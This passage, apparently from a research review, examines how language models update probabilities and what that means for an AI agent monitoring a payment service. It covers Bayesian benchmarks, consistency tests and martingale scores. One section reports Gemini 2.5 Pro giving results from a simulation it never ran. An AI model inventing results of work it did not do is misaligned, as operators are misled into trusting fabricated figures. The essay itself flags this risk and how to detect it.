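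An alert is more like the description of Jason than an exercise, because it may look like a typical outage and comes with no instruction to compute a posterior.

### Proteins that do not exist

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses invented subject matter so that models can't rely on memorised answers. In its test, ProteinWorld, a model has to identify an unknown protein. Each world has eight proteins and eight attributes, all made up, and six experiments that reveal something about those attributes. The numbers are random. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, how its attributes are distributed, and the results so far. After each experiment, the model gives a probability for each protein.

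Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and made each protein the right answer once in each world, for 40 runs of up to six experiments each. They calculated the reference posterior from the same information.

In the simple version, every attribute follows a bell curve and each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute, so the likelihood of a result is the height of the protein's bell curve at that value. In one worked example, four proteins have equal priors and an experiment measures the "Helix-Torsion Index" at −1.47. The height of the curve at that value is 0.354 for Xylocorein (mean −0.78, variance 0.43) and 0.012 for Nebulase (mean 0.94, variance 0.81), so the result is 29 times as likely for Xylocorein. The result practically rules out the other two proteins, which leaves posteriors of 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

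Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave exactly these figures when it could reason first. With reasoning switched off, it answered 64.3% and 35.7%. The evidence moved its log-odds by 0.6 instead of 3.4, so the evidence weight c was about 0.17. That is more conservative than the average person in the experiments with chips. A monitor with the same c and the correct prior would put the probability of a fault after the payment service's alarm at 0.2% instead of 9%. This is one answer to one problem, and models were not consistently conservative. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models without reasoning often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

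To score the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference posterior:

divergence = Σ p(reference) × ln [p(reference) / p(model)],

where the sum runs over all the proteins. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and Gemma's answer without reasoning scores 0.32. The measure is lopsided on purpose. A model loses much more by ruling out a protein that is still possible than by keeping one that should be ruled out. The same priority makes sense for a monitor, because a fault with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence.

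Five models took the test without reasoning, and all diverged substantially from the reference after only a few experiments. The weaker ones did little better than guessing. Filbry and colleagues also ran a program that updated perfectly and chose its own experiments. By the end, the models gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than this program did.

Three of the five models also have a reasoning mode. When they used it, their divergence stayed close to zero however many results they had to combine, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the perfect updater. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips or cases where a model reached its length limit before finishing the calculation. Reasoning also helped a great deal in a game of Twenty Questions, where the models had to supply the likelihoods themselves, but the results were less exact.

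After reaching the correct posterior, the models often went on checking their arithmetic for thousands of tokens. A monitor that did this for every window of the payment service would use millions of tokens a week confirming answers it already had.

### When the sum cannot be done by hand

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on each other through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several attributes at once. The probability of a result for a given protein is an average over all the attribute values that protein could have. No formula gives this average exactly, so the usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attribute values and averages the result's probability across them.

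Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, set the problem up correctly, identified that the problem had no exact solution, and named Monte Carlo simulation as the right method. It could not run code, but it reported results from a simulation it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues then told it not to simulate, it switched to rough approximations. Finally, they let it run Python code. The table shows its answers to one problem with four equally likely proteins. The last row gives the result of the divergence formula for each answer, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as in the study.

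| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

The invented simulation gave a confident answer but ranked the wrong protein first. The approximations ranked the right one first, but they score worse because they ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. One result pointed to a positive value for an attribute that is usually negative in these two proteins, and Gemini treated it as always negative.

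When it could run code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein, and the small remaining differences are what random sampling would produce. Across the full set of runs, its divergence from the reference and its shortfall in identifying proteins also fell to nearly zero. Filbry and colleagues tested code execution only with Gemini.

Not every model invents results. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to approximation. But invented results are a serious risk in a monitor, because an operator who reads that a simulation gave a 10% chance of a fault has no reason to suspect that nobody ran it. A tester can check for this in the agent's record of tool calls, which lists every program that ran.

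### Bigger models, without reasoning

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether larger models update better even when they can't reason first. It tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models received evidence one piece at a time, as in the experiments with poker chips. After each piece, the researchers read each model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

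In the simplest task, models were given the results of 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the reference probability of heads after 75 heads in 100 flips is 76/102, or 74.5%. The smaller models tended to give probabilities too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly, but their probabilities were often too extreme, near 0 or 100%.

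Part of this overreaction may come from inferring beliefs from token probabilities, since a model that correctly estimates the bias at 75% should still predict "heads" every time. ProteinWorld avoids this problem because its models stated their probabilities directly.

Gupta and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly update correctly on a series of flips, and that most of the error comes from the coin bias the models assume before seeing any flips. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias in the prompt. Samanta and colleagues accept that models have this ability, but think it appears only under favourable conditions.

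In their next task, Samanta and colleagues separately tested whether a model can work something out and whether it can use the result. The model read descriptions of four types of film viewer, then saw 50 ratings by one viewer. It had to identify the viewer's type and predict how that viewer would rate another film. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

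| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

Larger Qwen models were better at recognising the viewer, but their rating predictions were further from the reference. The Llama models showed much the same pattern. Telling a model which type it had just inferred improved some predictions, which suggests that the models did not always use their inferences.

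The widening distance in the last column exaggerates the problem, though. The prompt included only each type's average rating for a film, while the reference used the full spread of ratings, so no model could have matched it exactly. As with the coin, a model that outputs the most likely rating will also look overconfident. The average error of the rating predictions generally fell or levelled off as the models received more ratings.

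A monitor would make the equivalent mistake if it recognised that a release was probably bad but judged the next alarm as if the release were good. In the earlier example of a possible bad release, it would still put the probability of a fault at 9% when the correct figure had risen to 92%.

### Current frontier models

The models in ProteinWorld and *BayesBench* were smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the study concerns whether a model's probabilities agree with each other, but some of the problems state every number. In one kind, which is close to monitoring, the model reads an inspection log from a faulty machine, along with the rate of each symptom under three possible causes, and gives the probability of each cause.

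All seven models solved the fully specified logs, tables and track records almost exactly. When Potash compared a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other probabilities, the average gap on these problems was at most 0.055 in log-odds, or about 1.4 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Most of the models were tested on only five problems of each kind, so the test could easily have missed an occasional failure. On a wider set of problems that also included chains of linked claims, DeepSeek V4-Pro made some errors that persisted however Potash worded the question, even when the problem gave every number.

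Potash's results also make the amount of reasoning required seem less worrying. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent models over the whole test and used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, respectively, compared with 16,900 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the task slightly harder by having the model work out the rates. They gave it a list of past cases, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. They also asked for decisions at nine ratios between the penalties for the two possible errors. With one feature or none, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that incurred a penalty when they could reason. With five features they did, mainly because their probabilities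 were wrong. But the models were not told that only the *number* of features present affected the outcome. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues marked the answers against a different reading of the same data, so some of them came from a reasonable guess about an unstated rule.

Reasoning affected decisions as well as probabilities. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the correct probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the better action with reasoning, but did so 87% to 90% of the time without it.

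### How rare were the events?

These tests used moderate priors, and their lowest probabilities were much higher than 1 in 1,000, so they provide little evidence about how a model handles a failure rate that low.

| Test | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Li and Rui, professors | 25% prior |
| Filbry and colleagues, worked examples | 25% prior |
| Potash | 10%, for both causes and outcomes |
| Sun and colleagues | 2% posterior |
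| Talboy and Fuller, mammography | 1% prior |

Filbry and colleagues do not report the priors in their main runs. With eight proteins, equal priors would be 12.5% each.

*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which describes a system that checks and repairs a model's answers, includes a standard textbook question with a low prior. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Assuming that the test catches every real case, a person who tests positive has a 1.96% chance of having the disease, and the model gave this answer. However, its working defined the false-positive rate as the chance of a positive result in somebody who *has* the disease. The automatic checker caught this error but wrongly reported that it invalidated the final probability. The repaired answer has a new definition and the same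 1.96%. This single answer to a well-known question can't show how often models get such problems right.

Rare events should be hardly any harder than common ones for a model that writes out the calculation, since multiplying by 0.001 takes the same steps as multiplying by 0.1. The results from reasoning models therefore probably apply to the payment service when the prompt states its rates. This is an inference, and a misplaced decimal point would do more damage in the payment service.

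Models that answer without calculating may neglect the base rate, which causes much larger errors when the event is rare. A model that ignores a 25% prior overstates the odds by a factor of 3. If it ignores a prior of 1 in 1,000, it overstates them by a factor of 999, and puts the probability of a fault after the payment service's alarm at 99% instead of 9%. In Li and Rui's test with the typical computer scientist, GPT-4o had a prior weight of about 0.1, which would give an answer of 98% for the payment service.

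Common scoring methods can also hide errors about rare events. Potash treats any probability below 1% as 1%, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 count as the same answer. The divergence used in ProteinWorld has no such floor, but it still penalizes these errors only slightly. If the correct probability of a fault is 0.1% and a model's answer is 1%, the divergence is only 0.007, compared with 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. Yet a monitor that starts from 1% will put the probability of a fault at 50% after the next alarm, when it should be 9%.

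## Do models update consistently when they must supply the numbers?

Real log lines come without probabilities. Suppose the payment service logs "connection pool exhausted, retrying". The agent has to estimate how often the service fails, how often this line appears during a fault, and how often it appears in normal windows. Without measured rates, a tester has no reference posterior to compare the agent's answer with.

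A tester can still check whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other. In most studies they are only roughly consistent, though recent reasoning models are more consistent. Consistent estimates can also be wrong, and in some tests models performed better when they violated Bayes' rule.

### Multiplying the model's own numbers

One way to test consistency is to ask the model for its prior and its two likelihoods, combine them with Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the posterior the model gives directly. Each question can be asked in a separate conversation so that the model can't adjust one answer to match another.

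Suppose the model puts the probability of a fault at 0.5%, and estimates that the log line appears in 40% of windows with a fault and 2% of windows without one. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the posterior should be about 9%. If the model answers 60% when it sees the line, its log-odds have risen by 5.7, when they should have risen by only 3.0 according to its own estimates. The test shows that the four numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

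Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model take in evidence in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They call the deviation from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the model spread its belief over four fixed hypotheses, and the researchers measured how far its posterior diverged from the product of its own prior and likelihoods. Some approaches gave nearly Bayesian updates, but in others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb picked up in training.

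The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian computation. Bayes' rule makes the best possible use of correct inputs, so if a rule of thumb does better, the inputs are probably wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

The payment service example shows how this could happen. Suppose the log line appears in 50% of windows with a fault and 10% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 5. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the correct posterior is 0.5%. A model trained on many incident reports might associate the line with outages and estimate 90% and 1% instead, a ratio of 90. Bayes' rule then gives 8%. If the same model gives a posterior of 1% when asked for it directly, that answer is inconsistent with its likelihood estimates but much closer to the correct posterior.

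Dependent evidence, such as ten log lines from one failing sensor, could have the same effect. A direct judgement might allow for the dependence, even if the model can't express it as a number.

Edwards wanted experts to judge the likelihoods and a machine to multiply them. Chen and colleagues' result is a reason not to use a language model as the expert. The calculation helps if the likelihoods come from incident records, but it may turn a fair judgement into a bad one if the model supplies them.

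Reasoning makes models more consistent. In Filbry and colleagues' game of Twenty Questions, modern reasoning models stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence.

Telling a model to be Bayesian seems to help less. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models approximate Bayesian updating well by default. Stronger evidence moved them further, and the order of the evidence made only some difference. But every model deviated from Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told it to follow the rule.

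### Does consistency improve with scale?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made the same kind of comparison using the probabilities that models assign to text, without asking the models for numbers. In one example, a speaker whose favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen says "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers took the probability the model assigned to this remark if the speaker preferred one author and divided it by the probability if the speaker preferred the other. The logarithm of this ratio is the expected update. They compared it with how much the remark actually changed the model's log-odds between the two names.

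They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of names, remarks and earlier conversation, in ten categories. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and actual updates. They also fitted a line through the points, and its slope corresponds to the evidence weight c.

| Model family | Parameters (billions), smaller → larger | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
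| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Larger models had higher coefficients, with one exception in the GPT-2 family. Even the best model in the table updated in the right direction only 76% of the time. Every slope was below 0.5, so the models updated less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. After the payment service's alarm, a monitor with the highest slope, 0.48, and the correct prior would put the probability of a fault at 0.9% instead of 9%.

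It is too early to call this conservatism. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the remark was improbable text, and they suspect that the remarks were much less probable than the names. A sentence can be improbable because of its wording as well as its meaning. Random error in the expected updates would also lower the slope.

An earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reached the opposite conclusion about scale. According to a summary of that version, it used a Bayesian Coherence *Error* to measure how far models deviated from Bayes' rule, and found that larger models deviated more. Both versions used ten categories and five model families. The main change was that the later version measured a correlation instead of the size of the error.

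The two measures can disagree because larger models tend to make more extreme predictions. A small model's likelihoods might hardly distinguish the two authors, so its expected updates are all about 0.5 in either direction. If its actual updates are the same size but go in random directions, its correlation is near zero, yet its error is at most about 1. If a large model has expected updates of about 6 and always moves in the right direction but half as far as it should, its correlation is perfect but its error is about 3. Imran and colleagues suggest this explanation for an older study that also found no improvement with scale, though they did not prove it.

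The correlation is the better measure of whether a model recognises which evidence is strong, but it does not measure whether the model updates by the right amount, which a monitor also has to do. The results cover only models of up to about 15 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions or to reason, so they are weak evidence about the agents that companies now use.

### A likelihood of zero

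When models do state likelihoods, the numbers can be too extreme to use. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) replicated experiments that Cao and colleagues ran on people in 2019. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated the chance again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Each model did this in 420 separate conversations.

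In 99% to 100% of the trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Dividing by zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the person who performed surgery must be the doctor. Vitali and Banaji found that both models came close to the Bayesian posterior, about as close as people had. But this doesn't show that the models used the base rate well, because the correct answer didn't depend on it.

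The order of the questions mattered too. Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 conversations when it estimated the likelihoods first, but its median posterior was 95% when it estimated them afterwards. The 95% is more sensible, since a nurse might conceivably have performed surgery, but it contradicts the 0% likelihood that Claude then gave.

Zero is nearly right for nurses, but it would be a serious mistake for a detector's false-positive rate, because it puts the probability of a fault after any alarm at 100%. A model that rounds 0.4% down to 0% therefore ignores the base rate, and no later evidence can lower its estimate unless that evidence is impossible during a fault. Asking for the number of false alarms in 100,000 normal windows would make this rounding less likely.

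### Fifty facts and a poker table

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches data sets for findings that would surprise a language model. To measure surprise, the system needs the model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment. In an example added in February 2026, GPT-4o's prior for the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After the researchers showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its belief fell to 0.51.

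If the facts on both sides were equally strong, the likelihood ratio was 1 and the belief should have stayed at 0.96. GPT-4o kept only about 1% of its prior log-odds, so its prior weight d was close to zero. A monitor that updated this way would raise the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 50% whenever good and bad signs balanced.

The drop may have been reasonable. The researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of supporting and contrary facts, but GPT-4o may have treated them as a fair sample of what is known about health and lifespan. If health strongly predicts lifespan, 25 contrary facts out of 50 would be surprising in such a sample, and the belief should fall. Testing only one hypothesis can't show whether this or neglect of the prior caused the drop.

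Agarwal and colleagues combined the prior and the evidence explicitly and got 0.74, which is not the Bayesian answer either. AutoDiscovery estimates a belief by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, then combines the answers from before and after the evidence in a Beta distribution. With 30 answers at each stage, its usual number for GPT-4o, nearly all of the first 30 and about half of the second 30 are "true". Adding one imaginary answer on each side gives 46 out of 62, or 0.74. Balanced evidence should leave the prior unchanged, but this formula pulls the estimate toward one half. Explicit combination kept the prior from disappearing, but the 0.74 partly reflects the designers' choice of how heavily to count the evidence. Tripling that weight would lower the result to about 0.6.

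Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, tested an agent whose evidence came from another player's behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B played two-player poker and gave 1,084 estimates of what its opponent was holding. The researchers calculated two reference distributions, one using only the cards the model could see and one that also accounted for the opponent's bets.

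The model's estimates were closer to the first, as if it had given too little weight to the opponent's actions. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but too consistent to be chance. The model also neglected the base rate. Most poker hands are bad, and the full calculation gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 66%, but the model gave them 17%. A monitor might similarly underestimate the probability that an alarm is false when nearly all alarms are.

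The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain describe them as steps of nearly fixed size, largely independent of the strength of the evidence. A regression would hide this pattern. Its slope, c, equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so if the updates are three to six times as spread out as they should be, c is about 0.2 to 0.4. A slope in that range looks like ordinary conservatism, which is reacting too weakly to the right evidence, even though this model reacted strongly to almost anything.

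### The martingale test

Another test needs no likelihoods. If an agent expects its belief to be higher after the next piece of evidence, it should raise the belief now. Its average posterior must therefore equal its prior, a rule that probability theory calls the martingale property. It follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability, with e standing for each possible piece of evidence:

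Σ P(e) × P(F|e) = Σ P(F and e) = P(F).

In the payment service example, 1.1% of windows have an alarm, which raises the probability of a fault to 9%. The other 98.9% are silent, which lowers it to 0.001%. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.1%, the same as the prior.

The martingale property concerns the average size of the updates, so belief can still fall more often than it rises. The payment monitor's belief falls slightly in nearly every window and occasionally jumps. There is a 58% chance that no alarm sounds in 50 windows, in which case every update is downward even if the monitor is perfect. A martingale test on rare failures therefore needs a record long enough to include some alarms.

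A monitor that never changes its estimate passes the test, so passing doesn't prove good updating. A monitor can also fail the test even though its updates are correct. Suppose a monitor reads the detector correctly but starts from a prior of 1% when the true rate is 0.1%. Its belief goes to 50% after an alarm and 0.01% after silence. Over real windows, the updated belief averages 0.56%, down from 1%. An observer who sees this predictable fall might blame the updates, although the only mistake is in the prior.

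*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck et al., 2024) tested language models for this property and found violations when models learned from examples in their prompts. The same rule also links the estimate for a whole population to the estimates for its parts, and *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that models often break it in this case. Averaging a model's estimates for small subgroups gave better results than asking about the whole population. Someone who needs a prior for the payment service might therefore do better to ask separately for the fault rate just after a release and at other times, then average the two.

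He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a single number. They fit a line to many updates,

change in belief = M × prior + constant,

and the slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more convinced of what it already thought. They call this entrenchment. If M is negative, beliefs tend to retreat from where they started, which suggests that the model overreacts to new information. Since the score uses percentage points, a monitor that hovers between 0.1% and 1% could make tenfold errors that hardly affect it.

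### Entrenchment or overreaction?

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's confidence in its answer at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive, indicating entrenchment, in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt.

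The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.037, each step of reasoning raises a forecast that starts at 90% by about 3 percentage points relative to one that starts at 10%. Instructing the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated instead, the forecasting scores showed no clear pattern, but every score for paper decisions was positive.

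M could also be positive merely because a model opens with a cautious sentence even when it is fairly sure, then states its view plainly at the end. The judge would then see its beliefs move away from 50%. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with the main one, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because they read the same cautious openings. He and colleagues' strongest evidence against it is that forecasts were less accurate in the setups where M was larger, which one would not expect if the models were only becoming more candid.

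A model's probabilities can also drift when it gets no new information. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model answered the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Those answers acted as evidence, so its probabilities drifted at first, violating the martingale property, and settled after enough repetitions.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error, overreaction. Five frontier models chose batches of experiments in seven tasks, such as finding the best protein variant or reaction recipe, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be part of the best recipe. Every model had a negative Martingale Score in every task, which indicates overreaction. Their beliefs also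 moved more than their uncertainty fell, the same sign of overreaction that Augenblick and colleagues looked for in markets. The first results caused the largest movement.

Akke and colleagues also corrected a bias in the score. Suppose a model's belief stays at 50%, but the judge misreads it as 60% the first time. The next reading will on average be 50%, so the belief appears to fall by 10 points. Likewise, a reading that is too low tends to be followed by an apparent rise. Both changes look just like overreaction, so if random misreadings account for 5% of the variation in the measured priors, a perfect updater scores −0.05 instead of zero.

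The bias can't explain why the two studies disagree, because it makes entrenched models look less entrenched, and correcting for it moves the studies' results further apart. With the same 5% of noise, He and colleagues' forecasting score would rise from 0.037 to about 0.09 after correction. Akke and colleagues' scores stayed negative after correction.

The choice of models is a less likely explanation than the task. He and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, while Akke and colleagues used newer ones such as GPT-5.4, so a change between generations is possible. But the models within each study mostly erred in the same direction. The same model, GPT-4o, also became entrenched when it reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and papers, yet gave up a prior of 0.96 when Agarwal and colleagues showed it fifty facts.

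The tasks differed in what happened between the two measurements. He and colleagues measured how a model's belief changed while it reasoned, and they note that they did not study its response to new outside evidence. Akke and colleagues measured how belief changed after new experimental results arrived. The models already knew something about the subjects of these tasks, which might have mattered, so Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with generic labels and then removed the chemistry altogether. The models overreacted in every version. The arrival of new data therefore seems to matter more than how much the model already knows.

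Some of the apparent overreaction may still come from bad priors. A model that starts out too confident in the wrong ingredient has to lower that confidence when results come in, and this would appear as overreaction on both of Akke and colleagues' measures even if the model interpreted the results correctly. Bad priors would fit the large first step, but they fit less well with the version without any chemistry, where the model had little reason to be confident about anything. Asking the models for their likelihoods as well would distinguish bad priors from overreaction to the results.

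If the task is the explanation, one monitor could make both errors in turn. It would first update too far on an alarm, and reasoning at length about the alarm would then make it more certain of whatever it had concluded. Neither study measured both stages in the same model on the same problem.

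## How do models react to a rare failure in a long record?

Often a monitor's only evidence is a long record of normal service with an occasional fault. Researchers have mostly studied this case by having models choose repeatedly between the same options and inferring the models' expectations from their choices. Small models that answer immediately react strongly to the latest outcome, then behave as if it had never happened. Frontier reasoning models use short records much better. But an agent that runs for days can't keep the whole record in context, so it relies on notes and summaries, which introduce their own errors.

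### An option that usually pays

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave models and people the same choice 100 times. Option A always paid 0. Option B paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, so it lost 0.1 points per round on average. Participants didn't know these odds. After each choice they saw the payoffs of both options, so they could learn about B even when they chose A.

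The experiment used 40 agents per model, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in each of two formats. In the chat format, earlier rounds stayed in the conversation history. In the other format, every prompt repeated the full record. The table also shows how often choices matched two simple rules: pick the option that paid more in the last round, or pick the one with the better average so far.

| | Chose the losing option | Matched "last round" | Matched "average so far" |
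|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full record | 90% | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full record | 74% | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 94% | 52% |
| People | 71% | 67% | 46% |

Models and people both acted as if the large loss were rarer than it was, as people usually do when they learn from experience. But the models reached this result differently from people. They mostly avoided B right after a loss, and almost all returned to it one round later. An agent that considered only the last round would choose B after every +1, or 90% of the time, which is how often GPT-4o mini chose it with the full record. Avoiding B for a single round gains nothing, because a loss is no more likely right after another loss.

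People reacted less strongly than the models at first, but their reaction lasted longer. After choosing B and losing 10, 67% chose it again in the next round, compared with 78% after a gain. They were least cautious three rounds after a loss, then grew more cautious again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this fall and rise in caution to people searching for patterns in the outcomes.

The task is harder than it looks because the true chance of a loss is only slightly above 1 in 11, or 9.1%, the level below which B is worth choosing. Even after 100 rounds, there is a 45% chance that the observed loss rate is below 1 in 11, so somebody who kept a perfect running average would choose B about half the time. But if a loss made them abandon B, they would not return to it after one round. For example, if they had seen 4 losses in 45 rounds, a fifth in the next round would raise the observed rate from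 8.9% to 10.9%, and it would take ten rounds without a loss to bring it below 9.1% again.

Overall choice rates can also hide how a model chooses. In a mirror-image task, A gave 0, while B gave −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 otherwise, which made B slightly better on average. In the chat format, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices matched a rule of staying after a positive payoff and switching after anything else. Since A gave 0 and B usually gave −1, the model mostly alternated between them. It therefore chose B 49% of the time, which looks like indifference.

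These results are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small, cheap models from 2024, and they had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work out an average first. Horowitz and Plonsky also did not ask them how likely a loss was, so the models may have estimated the rate correctly but failed to use it. A 10% failure rate is also not rare by safety standards.

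Other tasks give different results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Each card gives a reward, and some also impose a penalty. Models from four companies chose almost optimally, though the frequency of penalties affected their choices more than it affected people's. The task is famous in psychology, so the models' training data may have included which decks to avoid.

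Models can also give too much weight to the earliest outcomes. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two peers to give work to in each of 50 rounds. They settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept to it, and in many runs they had picked the worse one. An agent that stops giving work to a peer also stops learning how good that peer is. A monitor could make the same mistake by muting a detector after two early false alarms.

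### Reading the whole list at once

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. Some questions stated the payoffs and probabilities. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each gamble. The rarest outcome was a loss of 7 with probability 0.10, in a gamble paired with one that lost 4 with probability 0.20.

Across the questions, the choices of the frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of somebody who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Switching from stated probabilities to lists made only a moderate difference to the frontier reasoning models, but it moved the conversational models' choices much further from expected value and people's choices slightly towards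 it.

A short list can mislead even a reader who makes no mistakes. With 20 payoffs from each gamble in the pair above, the option that is worse on average looks better roughly four times in ten. This may be partly why many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. But it can't explain why conversational models shifted so much more than reasoning models, since both faced the same kind of list.

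Ge and colleagues think the main difference is training in mathematical reasoning, because pairs of open-weight models with and without it fell into different groups. That makes sense for this task, because a model that works step by step can count the outcomes and average them. But open-weight reasoning models shifted far more than the frontier ones when they had to use lists, so reasoning ability alone is not enough.

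Most of the frontier conversational models seemed to give too much weight to small probabilities when they read lists, the opposite of what Horowitz and Plonsky found. This estimate comes from a mathematical model of choice that fitted the language models' answers poorly. Still, a difference between the tasks could produce both errors. A rare loss in a list is part of the text the model reads before choosing, whereas in repeated play the latest outcome is nearly always a win.

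The results for frontier models are encouraging for monitoring, but they cover only easy records. The longest list had 100 entries, and the rarest outcome had a probability of 10%. A record long enough to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 has thousands of entries, and an agent would be better off counting them with a program than reading them.

### When the system itself may change

In these gambles the odds never change. A monitor also has to judge whether a surprising result is noise or a sign that the system has changed. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen studied this in 2011 by asking people to forecast the next day's demand for a product, and Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated the experiment with 11 language models. A smoothing factor α measures how far a forecaster moves towards the latest figure:

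new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast).

α should be 0 in the stable condition, where every surprise is noise, and 0.94 in the unstable condition, where most of each surprise reflects a lasting change.

| | Stable (α) | Unstable (α) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational forecaster | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
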